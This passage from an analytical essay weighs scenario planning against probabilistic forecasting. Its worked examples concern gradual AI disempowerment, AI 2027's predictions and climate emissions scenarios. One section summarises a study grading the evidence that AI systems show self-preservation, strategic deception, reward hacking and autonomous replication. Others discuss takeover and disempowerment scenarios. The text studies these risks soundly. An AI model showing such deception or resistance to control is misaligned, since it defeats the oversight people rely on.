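Some planners tell managers to treat all scenarios as equally likely. Equal weights are still probabilities, and they depend on which uncertainties the team chose for its grid. In the example above, governments come to depend on a few taxpayers in one of four futures, so a reader who weights the futures equally gives that outcome 25%. If the team had chosen other uncertainties, two of the four futures might have ended that way, and the same reader would have said 50% without learning anything about the world. Planners can also weight scenarios equally without noticing.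 In one procedure that Wright and colleagues describe, planners rank every combination of a strategy and a scenario from best to worst, then add up each strategy's ranks. This penalizes a strategy as much for failing in a far-fetched future as for failing in a likely one. Climate researchers have argued over similar problems with emissions scenarios that came without probabilities.

Wack's most basic reason was that he wanted to change minds. Managers act on a mental picture of the world, and he thought a forecast that contradicts this picture has almost no effect on them. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns (2013), in *Does the intuitive logics method*, identify three common aims of scenario work in earlier research: understanding causes, challenging conventional thinking and improving decisions. None of these aims requires the team to predict which story will come true.

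However, scenarios can change people's minds without improving their judgement. Shell's managers came to expect scarce and expensive oil, and they were right, but a persuasive planner with a false theory could have changed their minds just as thoroughly. Testing whether scenarios improve judgement requires comparing what people expected with what happened, which is possible only if they expected something definite.

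Wack wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil shock came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. This calculation needs no probabilities, but managers who learn that early preparation could be expensive still have to judge how likely a delay is before they decide whether to prepare early.

Another argument for leaving out probabilities is that teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely agree on how probable it is, so requiring numbers may divide people who will have to carry out a plan together. But their agreement may mean little, because one member may privately give the scenario a 2% chance and another 40%, and both can call it plausible. If they state their numbers and explain the difference, they may discover that one of them assumes governments will tax AI companies and the other assumes governments cannot.

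### Several futures and overconfidence

Planners hope that working with several futures will make people less overconfident, so that the ranges they give are not too narrow. Wack reproduces a forecast of world oil demand that a large and well-respected oil company made in 1978. The forecast gave a range, but by 1984 actual demand was far outside it. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

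Someone who has written a story about each extreme should find it harder to give a narrow range. But scenario exercises can also distort people's probabilities. After one such exercise, the probabilities Tetlock's experts gave added up to more than 100%.

Derbyshire and colleagues tested the stage of the method in which people choose two extreme outcomes. Participants did a simulated exercise about either further waves of coronavirus or the UK housing market. They looked at clusters of linked driving forces and gave a low and a high value for an outcome such as the number of deaths. The instructions asked for values that were extreme but "probable", extreme but "plausible", or "surprising".

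The values for "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly. "Surprising" drew more extreme values than either, and the complexity of the clusters made no difference. In a follow-up analysis, the researchers found that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in similar ways. If people treat the two words alike, asking for plausible outcomes does little to free them from assuming that the future will resemble the past, contrary to what defenders of intuitive logics say.

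The experiment has limits. Finding no significant difference between the two words does not prove that they have the same effect, and participants worked individually in a simulation, without the long group discussions of a real project. More extreme values are also not necessarily better. A forecast that house prices could fall by 99% or rise tenfold will rarely be wrong, but the range is so wide that it will rarely be useful. To show that people had become less overconfident, researchers would have to check how often the true value fell inside their ranges.

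### What "plausible" can mean

"Not impossible" is too weak a definition of plausibility, because it would make fifty heads in a row from a fair coin plausible. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* distinguishes plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability. Wack's three-miracles scenario illustrates the last two distinctions. It contained no contradiction, and oil companies would have welcomed it, but it was hard to believe once he had set out what it required.

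Derbyshire and colleagues review several stricter definitions of plausibility. Under one, a scenario is plausible if it fits what people know has happened in the past, and a study of scenario workshops found that participants do judge plausibility by past experience. Several steps in slow decline have precedents, such as the neglect of citizens in oil states, but the whole process has none. Whether readers call the story plausible may therefore depend on whether they check the steps one by one or look for a precedent for the whole.

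Another definition treats plausibility as a combination of likelihood and the strength of the knowledge behind it. This is more informative, but it reintroduces probability.

Judging stories by the past can also make them dull. Wright and colleagues criticise standard scenarios as "plausible but not very surprising", because teams reason forwards from familiar causes and issues in the news. One remedy is to start with an extreme success or failure and reason backwards to a chain of causes that could produce it. For slow decline, a team would start with a country in 2050 whose voters can no longer change anything, and ask how this came about. This may reveal paths that forward reasoning misses. But the team also has to assume an outcome and explain it, and Koehler found that doing so makes people more confident that the outcome will happen.

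### Potential surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed measuring an outcome's plausibility by how surprised a person would be if it happened. An outcome that would not surprise them at all scores zero, and one they consider impossible gets the highest score. This measure differs from probability in its basic rules. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire argues that Shackle's measure supports the use of plausibility and gives scenario planners a theory they have lacked.

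Suppose an official is thinking about 2050. She would not be surprised if voters still controlled policy, or if they had lost control, so she gives both outcomes a score of zero. She would be astonished if governments had abolished all taxes, so she gives that an 8 out of 10. If she used probabilities instead, giving voters a 70% chance of keeping control would leave at most 30% for their losing it. Potential surprise scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. If she later thinks of another unsurprising outcome, such as voters controlling local policy but not national policy, she can give it a zero too without changing the other scores. Tetlock's experts would have made no mistake if they had been using this scale.

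On this scale, at least one outcome on a complete list must score zero, since something has to happen. A story also cannot be less surprising than its most surprising part, just as it cannot be more probable than its least probable part. But surprise does not build up across steps as improbability does. If no step in the eight-step story of decline would surprise the reader once the earlier ones had happened, the whole story scores zero. If the same reader gave each step an independent 80% chance, the story would have a probability of 17%.

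An author can therefore keep adding unsurprising details without making the story's score worse. Yudkowsky wanted readers to feel each detail as a burden, but on Shackle's scale an unsurprising detail adds none. Two outcomes can also tie at zero even when a person considers one much more likely than the other. The official gives the same score to voters keeping control and to voters losing it, even if she would bet on the first at odds of twenty to one.

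### Rival stories in court

A court has to choose between competing stories. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo describe proof as a contest of relative plausibility. *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism* (Lazic, 2026) summarises their theory as follows. Judges and jurors compare the explanations that the two sides offer and reach a verdict when one is more plausible than the other by enough to meet the standard of proof. They consider how coherent and simple each explanation is, how much of the evidence it covers, and how well it fits what they already know.

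Writers on legal proof often treat this theory as a rival to probability, but Lazic thinks the two are compatible. The theory describes a task, and probability gives one way to carry it out. Saying that a computer sorts numbers similarly describes a task that several different procedures could perform. If judgements of plausibility are coherent, he argues, comparing two stories amounts to calculating their odds:

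P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

Here H₁ and H₂ are the rival stories and E is the evidence. Suppose that in H₁ governments stop needing their citizens' taxes and voters lose influence, while in H₂ voters force governments to share out the income from AI. A reader first considers H₂ twice as likely as H₁, then learns that large AI companies have gained privileged access to ministers. The reader thinks this is six times as likely under H₁ as under H₂. The new ratio is 6 × 1/2 = 3, so the reader now considers H₁ three times as likely as H₂.

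H₁ may still be improbable. If the two stories have a combined probability of 8%, H₁ has 6% and H₂ has 2%. Lazic requires the stories to exclude each other but not to cover every possibility. This matters more in planning, where the most likely future may be one that nobody has described, than in a trial, where the court must decide between two sides. A weak rival can also make any story look strong, so Lazic wants the defence to offer a real alternative explanation, not just a plea of not guilty.

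Lazic also suggests a penalty for stories that need many unlikely assumptions. If the evidence fits a lone murderer and a group of six unconnected people equally well, jurors should prefer the lone murderer. Under such a penalty, added detail counts against a story, which it does not on Shackle's scale.

His argument rests on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, who showed that numerical judgements of plausibility must follow the rules of probability if they meet certain consistency requirements. The theorem doesn't apply to Shackle's scale, which breaks Cox's assumption that the plausibility of a claim determines the plausibility of its denial. If it would be unsurprising for voters to lose control, it may or may not be surprising for them to keep it. Planners who want plausibility to be something other than probability have to reject an assumption of this kind, and as a result they can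 no longer say how many times more plausible one story is than another.

### Grading plausibility by evidence

Research on AI risk gives plausibility another meaning. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define it as the quality and direction of the available evidence, and state that it is not an estimate of probability. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control.

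Three of the authors independently rated each study on three questions:

- Does the test measure the property it is supposed to measure?
- Does it cover the whole of that property?
- Would the result hold outside the test?

They decided by majority vote whether each rating was reasonable, cautionary or insufficient. A single insufficient rating made the study's evidence "speculative". If most ratings were cautionary, the property was "weakly plausible" when the study had found evidence for it and "weakly implausible" when it had found evidence against it. If most were reasonable, the property was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" instead. They then combined the studies of each property into one label and checked how stricter or more generous raters might have changed it.

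| Property | Study assessments | Label | With stricter raters | With more generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals without supervision) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that fits training but not later use) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
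| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards it) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
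| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence on loss of control as "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. Their procedure has advantages over an unexplained verdict, because a critic can dispute a particular rating and a researcher can see which kind of test would strengthen the evidence. For instance, none of the studies received a "reasonable" rating for how well its result would hold outside the test.

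The labels are less useful for comparing risks. Goal misgeneralization's label rests on one study, yet it is the same label given to strategic deception, which was assessed seven times and received weak support in four of those assessments. "Speculative" can mean that the tests were poor or, as with autonomous replication, that two usable studies disagreed. Stricter raters would have labeled five of the six "weakly plausible" properties "speculative". The studies cover only systems available up to mid-2025, so newer systems may have behaved differently by the time the paper appeared.

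The overall summary by Uuk and colleagues, "weakly plausible", describes the general state of the evidence, although many readers will read it as a judgment of the danger. Uuk and colleagues decline to combine the labels for the eight properties into an estimate for loss of control itself, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties work together. They selected the properties because writers on loss of control consider them necessary for it. If all eight really are necessary, loss of control can be no more probable than the least probable of them, and the evidence points against one of them, situational awareness.

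The paper also leaves out "passive loss of control", in which competition and trust lead people to delegate decisions until they can no longer oversee them in practice. This is close to gradual disempowerment, so the label "weakly plausible" does not apply to the slow stories. Someone could grade those stories in the same way, and evidence about the early steps, such as how governments replace lost income tax, might receive good ratings. But no experiment can show how a whole society behaves after decades of delegation, so the later steps would probably remain speculative however likely they were.

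### Where plausibility fails

Plausibility is a reasonable test for deciding which stories deserve attention. It allows a team to study slow decline before anyone can defend an estimate of its probability. But many different stories pass the test. Voters might gradually lose their influence, they might tax AI companies and keep their influence, or progress in AI might stall before either happens. All three are plausible. Wack could rule out the three-miracles scenario only by arguing that it required several unlikely things to happen at once, which is an argument about probability.

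Knowing that a scenario is plausible is not enough to decide whether to spend money on preventing it. Suppose a government could pay $1 billion now for a measure that would prevent $20 billion of harm if slow decline occurs, and would otherwise achieve nothing. On average, the measure is worth its price if the probability of decline is above 5%. Officials don't need an exact probability, but they do have to judge whether it is above or below 5%.

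Scenarios can sometimes make probability less important. A measure that is worth its cost in all four futures of a scenario grid can be justified without probabilities, and better statistics on who receives the income from AI might qualify. Wright and colleagues suggest checking whether a strategy can be expanded or shrunk later, whether it spreads the organisation's risks, and whether insurance could cover its worst losses. But such protection usually costs something, and how much an organisation should pay for it depends on how likely the organisation is to need it.

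Millett recommends attaching probabilities to scenarios when a team has enough time and money, understands degrees of belief, and works for managers who are comfortable with numbers. Otherwise he would let the team use the Shell approach. These conditions depend on the organisation and not on the decision it faces. An organisation that dislikes numbers may still have four plausible futures and money to prepare for only one, and without some judgement of how likely each is, it may prepare for the one its managers find most interesting.

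## Methods that attach probabilities to scenarios

Planners who have to choose between several plausible futures need to assign probabilities, but exact stories are the wrong things to assign them to. A detailed story will almost certainly not happen as told, and a planner who knows that its probability is 0.01% still doesn't know whether to prepare for futures like it.

*AI 2027* has this problem. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published the scenario in April 2025. It gives a dated account of how an AI company automates its own research and, by the end of 2027, builds superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said that he and his co-authors tried to be as plausible as they could at the level of detail they had chosen. For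 example, they had to give their fictional AI particular goals, and Lifland recalled thinking that those goals had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

Lifland also explained why writers shouldn't just choose the most likely event at every point. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely month is always an ordinary one. A writer following this rule would describe three years without an extraordinary event, although the chance of at least one is about 67%.

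Forecasters can instead price:

- a class of futures, such as all those in which voters have lost control of policy by 2050, however it happened;
- a branch point, such as whether most households receive income from AI once wages have collapsed;
- an early sign, such as whether income and payroll taxes bring in less than 70% of US federal revenue in 2032.

Kalshi's contract on the Citrini essay priced a class of scenarios, since it would pay out in any future that met three of its five conditions. The main danger with such classes is that readers mistake the probability of the whole class for the probability of the one story that illustrates it.

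### Event trees

Engineers use event trees to study accidents in nuclear power stations. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains, an event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches wherever a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. Analysts multiply the conditional probabilities along each path through the tree to get that path's probability, then add the probabilities of all the paths that lead to the same outcome.

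A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted outcome to its causes. Analysts join causes with AND if the outcome needs all of them and with OR if any one is enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses this method to cover a set of scenarios that end in the same catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith's six premises follow a single path.

In an invented event tree for slow decline, the initiating event is a collapse in wages, and the outcome of interest is voters permanently losing their influence.

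| Do most households receive income from AI? | Do laws that protect voters' influence hold? | If not, do later reforms restore it? | Probability of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (40%) | Yes (80%) | | 32% |
| Yes (40%) | No (20%) | Yes (50%) | 4% |
| Yes (40%) | No (20%) | No (50%) | 4% |
| No (60%) | Yes (50%) | | 30% |
| No (60%) | No (50%) | Yes (20%) | 6% |
| No (60%) | No (50%) | No (80%) | 24% |

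The two paths that end in permanent loss of influence have a combined probability of 28%, given that wages have collapsed. If the chance of a wage collapse is 30%, the probability of losing influence in this way is 0.3 × 0.28, or about 8%.

The tree also helps people decide where to act. If income from AI itself protects voters' influence, a government that made sure most households received it would lower the probability of permanent loss after a wage collapse from 28% to 10%. But households might receive income, and laws might hold, because the government already listens to voters. In that case, paying people would lower the probability by less.

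Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which analysts look for as many credible accident scenarios as possible and give each step in them a probability. They can then compare the result with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that an organisation, regulator or society has decided to accept. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) considers the severity of each harm as well as its likelihood, and uses defined bands instead of exact figures. Most work on catastrophic AI risk is less explicit. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, such work typically deals with uncertainty through discussion or by exploring several scenarios.

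Probability bands suit a subject with so little data. The invented tree contains five separate estimates of the chance that something goes badly. If each could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points in either direction, the probability of permanent loss after a wage collapse could range from 16% to 43%.

Reactor engineers can estimate probabilities from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has similar records for laws that protect voters from the effects of AI. Event trees also fit slow decline badly because each safeguard in the tree either holds or fails, while a real law may lose its force gradually. The tree also runs in one direction, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which economic losses weaken voters, and weaker voters then lose more economically. An analyst could represent the loop by repeating the same branches for each decade, but the number of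 estimates would grow quickly.

### Question clusters

Forecasters who predict early signs soon find out whether they were right. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Planners write several plausible futures, then look for short-term questions whose answers would suggest which of them is arriving. Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview with Scoblic, describes these "question clusters" as groups of testable hypotheses. The questions resemble the signposts that intuitive logics teams choose, except that forecasters give each one a probability.

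The questions have to be precise. Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a set of slides on the method, recommends a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but a question about marrying a named person by this time next year passes. "Will voters lose influence?" also fails, so a cluster about governments that stop depending on their citizens might instead include the question about income and payroll taxes in 2032, and another about whether any G7 country lets AI reject welfare claims without human review by 2030.

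Once the outcomes are known, planners can calculate each forecaster's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose an official gives a 10% probability to the class of futures in which voters have lost control by 2050. She thinks that the tax sign has a 60% chance of appearing in those futures and a 20% chance in all others. Her forecast for the sign is then

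0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24, or 24%.

If the sign appears, she should raise her estimate of lost control to 0.06 / 0.24, or 25%. If it doesn't, she should lower it to about 5%.

Only the 24% can be checked in 2032. A colleague who also starts at 10% might give the sign a 40% chance of appearing if voters are going to lose control and a 22% chance otherwise. He would also forecast 24% and get the same Brier score, but if the sign appeared, he should raise his 10% to only about 17%. A good record on short-term questions therefore doesn't show that a forecaster understands how the signs relate to the long-term outcome.

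Planners can also count the same evidence twice. If the official saw three signs and treated each as independent evidence of the same strength, her estimate would rise from 10% to 75%. If all three appeared only because wages had fallen, and the second and third added no information to the first, her estimate should stay at 25%.

The think tank RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have since developed a five-step version of the approach, in which subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results work together. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes how teams focus on developments that are both important and uncertain. Planners who use intuitive logics choose their critical uncertainties the same way, so they could add forecasts without changing the early stages of their work.

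### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, developed a method for working out which questions are worth asking. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. They then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate.

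The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each event and how their view of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", which depends on both the size of the change and its likelihood.

The official's tax question is a simplified example of the idea. She has a 24% chance of raising her estimate by 15 percentage points and a 76% chance of lowering it by nearly 5, so the average change is about 7 points. A dramatic event that would raise her estimate from 10% to 60%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, would change it by about 1 point on average, so the tax question is more useful.

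McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the 10 AI questions that attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher for informativeness than all 10 platform questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. Their advantage was larger for questions about 2050 to 2070, but it was not statistically significant.

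The second most informative question for the superforecasters concerned "administrative disempowerment". The answer would be yes if, by 2030, AI systems in any country did one of the following:

- froze assets affecting at least 1% of the population or 0.5% of the economy for more than a year;
- prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election;
- restricted the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months;
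- limited internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months;
- legally restricted access to certain housing or jobs for more than 5% of citizens for at least a year.

This question is precise about a loss of human influence, but it might miss slow decline. Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline in which elections continue and nobody has to stop people from voting, because their votes gradually matter less. The answer to the question could be no every year while voters lost their influence. The questions were also chosen for what they reveal about extinction, so a different set might better detect a future in which people survive but can't steer their societies.

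The scores measure how much forecasters expect an event to change their minds, but their actual reactions may differ. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this starting in 2030, when the first answers will be known. They acknowledge that eight forecasters is a small group, that the questions were unusually hard, and that the method takes a lot of work.

### Dark Speculation

Event trees and question clusters only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a procedure for adding new ones while keeping the people who invent catastrophes apart from the people who price them:

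1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. A community of underwriters, people with experience of estimating risks for insurance, estimates how likely the catastrophe is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for harms that have already occurred.
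4. The agency combines the estimates into a figure for the total known risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates, then writes another story.

Their model for this is an exercise in which the US Treasury, under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In 2024 the Treasury described an attack at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with a date, a time and the boundaries of the affected area. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

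The detail lets an insurer answer the Treasury's question by looking up which buildings and employers it covers in that area. But as Carpenter and colleagues note, the Treasury asks mainly for losses, so its request is a good precedent for estimating the cost of an imagined catastrophe but not its likelihood. The same detail makes the exact event extremely improbable. An underwriter who had to give a probability should estimate it for similar attacks on large cities as a class, and would first have to decide which attacks count as similar. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much of a story matters for estimating its likely frequency and severity.

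In their mathematical model, the expected yearly loss from one type of catastrophe is

λ × ξ,

where λ is how often it happens per year and ξ is the average loss when it does. A catastrophe that happens once in 200 years and costs $40 billion has an expected loss of $200 million a year. The researchers compare the procedure with an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and notices each imagined danger only with probability π. On average this analyst misses (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 25%, the analyst counts $50 million of the $200 million and misses the other $150 million.

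This result depends on the errors in the underwriters' loss estimates cancelling out, and the researchers concede that without a real catastrophe there is "no reality check". If underwriters consistently overestimate new dangers, each additional story adds to the error in the total. The total can also be too large if the agency writes several versions of one catastrophe and underwriters price the whole class each time.

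The researchers consider what happens when people overestimate a frightening danger. They argue that separate underwriters can approach a story sceptically and give it a low probability. But their model assumes that the two groups are independent. They call this assumption "plausible" in the Treasury's exercise, leave any dependence between the groups to later work, and report no experiment to test it.

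Separating writers from underwriters stops writers from assigning probabilities to their own stories, but the underwriters' estimates could still be biased. Underwriters have to read the stories, and a vivid one might sway them, since just imagining an election result affected the predictions of Carroll's students. They may also learn over several rounds what kind of answer the agency finds useful. The test suggested for the Citrini essay would work here too. Only half of the underwriters would read the vivid version, and if that half gave higher probabilities, separating the groups would not have been enough to remove the effect of vividness.

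The procedure can also help when its probabilities are inaccurate, because a story with a clear causal structure can reveal a point at which somebody could prevent the disaster. The researchers suggest trying the whole procedure to find out whether it is useful. Their model deliberately leaves out slow trends, so it would need changes before anyone could use it for gradual disempowerment.

### Grading AI 2027

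Writers can also put dated predictions into a scenario and check them later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened. For each measurable prediction, the team calculated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The overall result was about 65%.

Individual results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the authors had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, while the scenario's leading company was worth that much in June. AI's effect on the speed of AI research was also behind schedule, but nobody can observe this directly. In a comment on the newsletter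 Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said that the low score on this measure mostly reflected a change of mind about how large the effect had been, and that the calculation used the team's best guess for February 2026.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the team grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, which gave results between 58% and 66%. The plain average of all 15 was 75%, and the median was 84%. Grouping is reasonable because it stops one topic from dominating, but it also puts the headline figure of 65% near the bottom of the range from 58% to 84%. In the scenario, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes place within 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

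*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the measures and averaging method. The team used 75% to forecast that AI would take over coding in mid-2027. The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because the team had removed some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had turned out badly.

The biggest error the August grading found was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey the team had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although the team thought attention had grown and wondered whether a different measure would have been better. The scenario's section on mid-2026 also described China's government bringing the country's AI projects together and giving priority to computing power, but the team saw no sign of this. These misses matter because they concern how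 people and governments react to AI, as do most steps in a story of slow decline.

Grading of this kind is still valuable. *AI 2027* gives dates and figures that critics can check, while a vague scenario can never be proved wrong. But the grading mainly tests how fast the early steps happen. It can't yet test whether advanced AI will have goals that conflict with human ones, or whether such systems could take control. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* complained that claims about alignment remain essentially unfalsifiable until something goes wrong.

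The grades provide little evidence about the outcome. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone and one in which humans survive. Both share the same events until a decision in 2027, so anything that happened in 2025 or 2026 fits them equally well. Many stories of slow decline would fit those early events too.

The forecasts from the August update are also conditional. The team now predicts when AI will reach each level of ability if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government intervenes to slow it down. A reader who thinks governments may intervene should expect later dates.

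### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no past cases to count and no well-tested theory like the one astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path. They have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that writing a guess as a percentage makes it look more rigorous than it is.

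Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good forecasting record helps much, because people earn those records on questions about ordinary events, and forecasts of extremely rare events are hard to score. Someone who gives 1% to each of a series of disasters and someone who gives 0.1% will both look excellent if none of them happens. It would take hundreds of comparable questions to tell the two forecasters apart. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible.

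One reply is that decisions depend on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. For example, the $1 billion measure was worth its price only if the probability of decline was above 5%. A government that rejects every measure that would be wasted in a safe world gives a lot of weight to the possibility that the world is safe. Officials therefore can't avoid judging likelihood, but their judgements may still be poor.

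Another reply is that people can criticise a stated probability. Harms could dispute particular stages of the 2.6% estimate by Bentham's Bulldog only because the blogger had written them down. The Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptical and concerned forecasters together to find out what would change their minds, which they could do without first agreeing on a probability. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, while the concerned group's most important questions tended to be about alignment.

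Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to the few levels of likelihood that common phrases express made them less accurate. This is good evidence that replacing every number with "likely" or "unlikely" loses useful information. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction or the loss of democratic control by 2100, because the study's forecasts were about events whose outcomes soon became known.

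*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends "reciprocal scoring" for questions that nobody can score for decades. This method asks top forecasters to predict one another's judgements, which gives them a reason to think carefully without having to wait until 2100 to be scored. However, it rewards them for agreeing, so a group that shares a mistake could score very well.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against a single figure for a distant outcome, such as the average 17% chance of extinction that experts gave in the conditional trees study. It is much weaker against forecasts of early signs, which people can check and learn from within a few years. A government could reasonably decide that the 17% figure does not justify banning a technology, yet use a 24% chance that income and payroll taxes shrink by 2032 to decide whether to start designing a replacement.

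## The dispute over probabilities for climate emissions scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios. Global warming, like gradual disempowerment, builds up over decades through choices that benefit the people who make them, and no single event marks the harm. Some researchers have written scenarios without probabilities and others have calculated probabilities from the same scenarios, so the two approaches can be compared on one problem.

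### The scenarios of 2000

Climate models need figures for future greenhouse gas emissions, which depend on how many people there will be, how rich they become and what fuels they burn. Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, an account of the dispute by the climatologist Stephen Schneider, expresses this for carbon dioxide as

CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (carbon / energy).

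The equation is true by definition, because everything on the right cancels except carbon. Suppose that by 2100 population grows by half, income per person triples, each dollar of output takes half as much energy, and each unit of energy releases 20% less carbon. Emissions are then 1.5 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.8 times what they were. The four factors affect one another, so a forecaster cannot estimate each one separately and multiply the results. Richer countries, for instance, can afford more efficient machinery.

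The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2000 it published 40 emissions scenarios, which six modelling teams had produced from four storylines about society.

| Family | Storyline |
|---|---|
| A1 | Rapid economic growth, with poorer regions catching up. Population peaks in mid-century. Variants rely on fossil fuels (A1FI), other energy sources (A1T) or a balance (A1B). |
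| A2 | Self-reliant regions, with slower growth in income and technology. Population keeps rising. |
| B1 | The same population as A1, but a cleaner service economy, greater equality and global cooperation on the environment. |
| B2 | Local solutions to environmental and social problems. Population rises more slowly than in A2. |

None of the 40 SRES scenarios included new policies to limit climate change. The IPCC left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios from the earlier literature and gave no probabilities to the rest. The IPCC's *The Main Characteristics of the Four SRES Storylines and Scenario Families* calls all 40 "equally valid". This could mean that the teams had done all of them competently or that all were equally likely, and a hurried reader could easily assume the latter.

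### Schneider's objection and the reply

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) argued that policy analysts needed probabilities to judge how serious the scenarios were. He had urged the team to provide subjective probabilities but failed to persuade them. He warned that if experts refused, users would have to work out their own.

In his later account, Schneider points out that politicians have to weigh warming against housing, security and clean water. A collision with a ten-kilometre asteroid would be catastrophic, but governments don't make it their main concern because its probability is about one in 100 million per year. By contrast, he put the chance of "nasty" climate events at one in two or more.

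He also thought it ridiculous to treat the egalitarian B1 scenario and the fossil-fuelled A1FI scenario as equally likely. When he asked audiences which was more probable, no more than half a dozen people out of thousands chose B1. A show of hands for a speaker with known views is poor evidence about the year 2100, but it does suggest that people who hear these scenarios without probabilities don't regard them as equally likely.

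Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but a society's future happens only once and depends on the choices people make.

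This reply partly misses Schneider's request, because he wanted degrees of belief. He also accepted that any exact scenario has practically zero probability, and wanted probabilities for whole storylines. The IPCC itself used degrees of belief elsewhere. *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities*, part of its 2001 assessment, called subjective judgements of likelihood unavoidable for many important climatic events. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether experts' beliefs about society in 2100 were good enough to publish.

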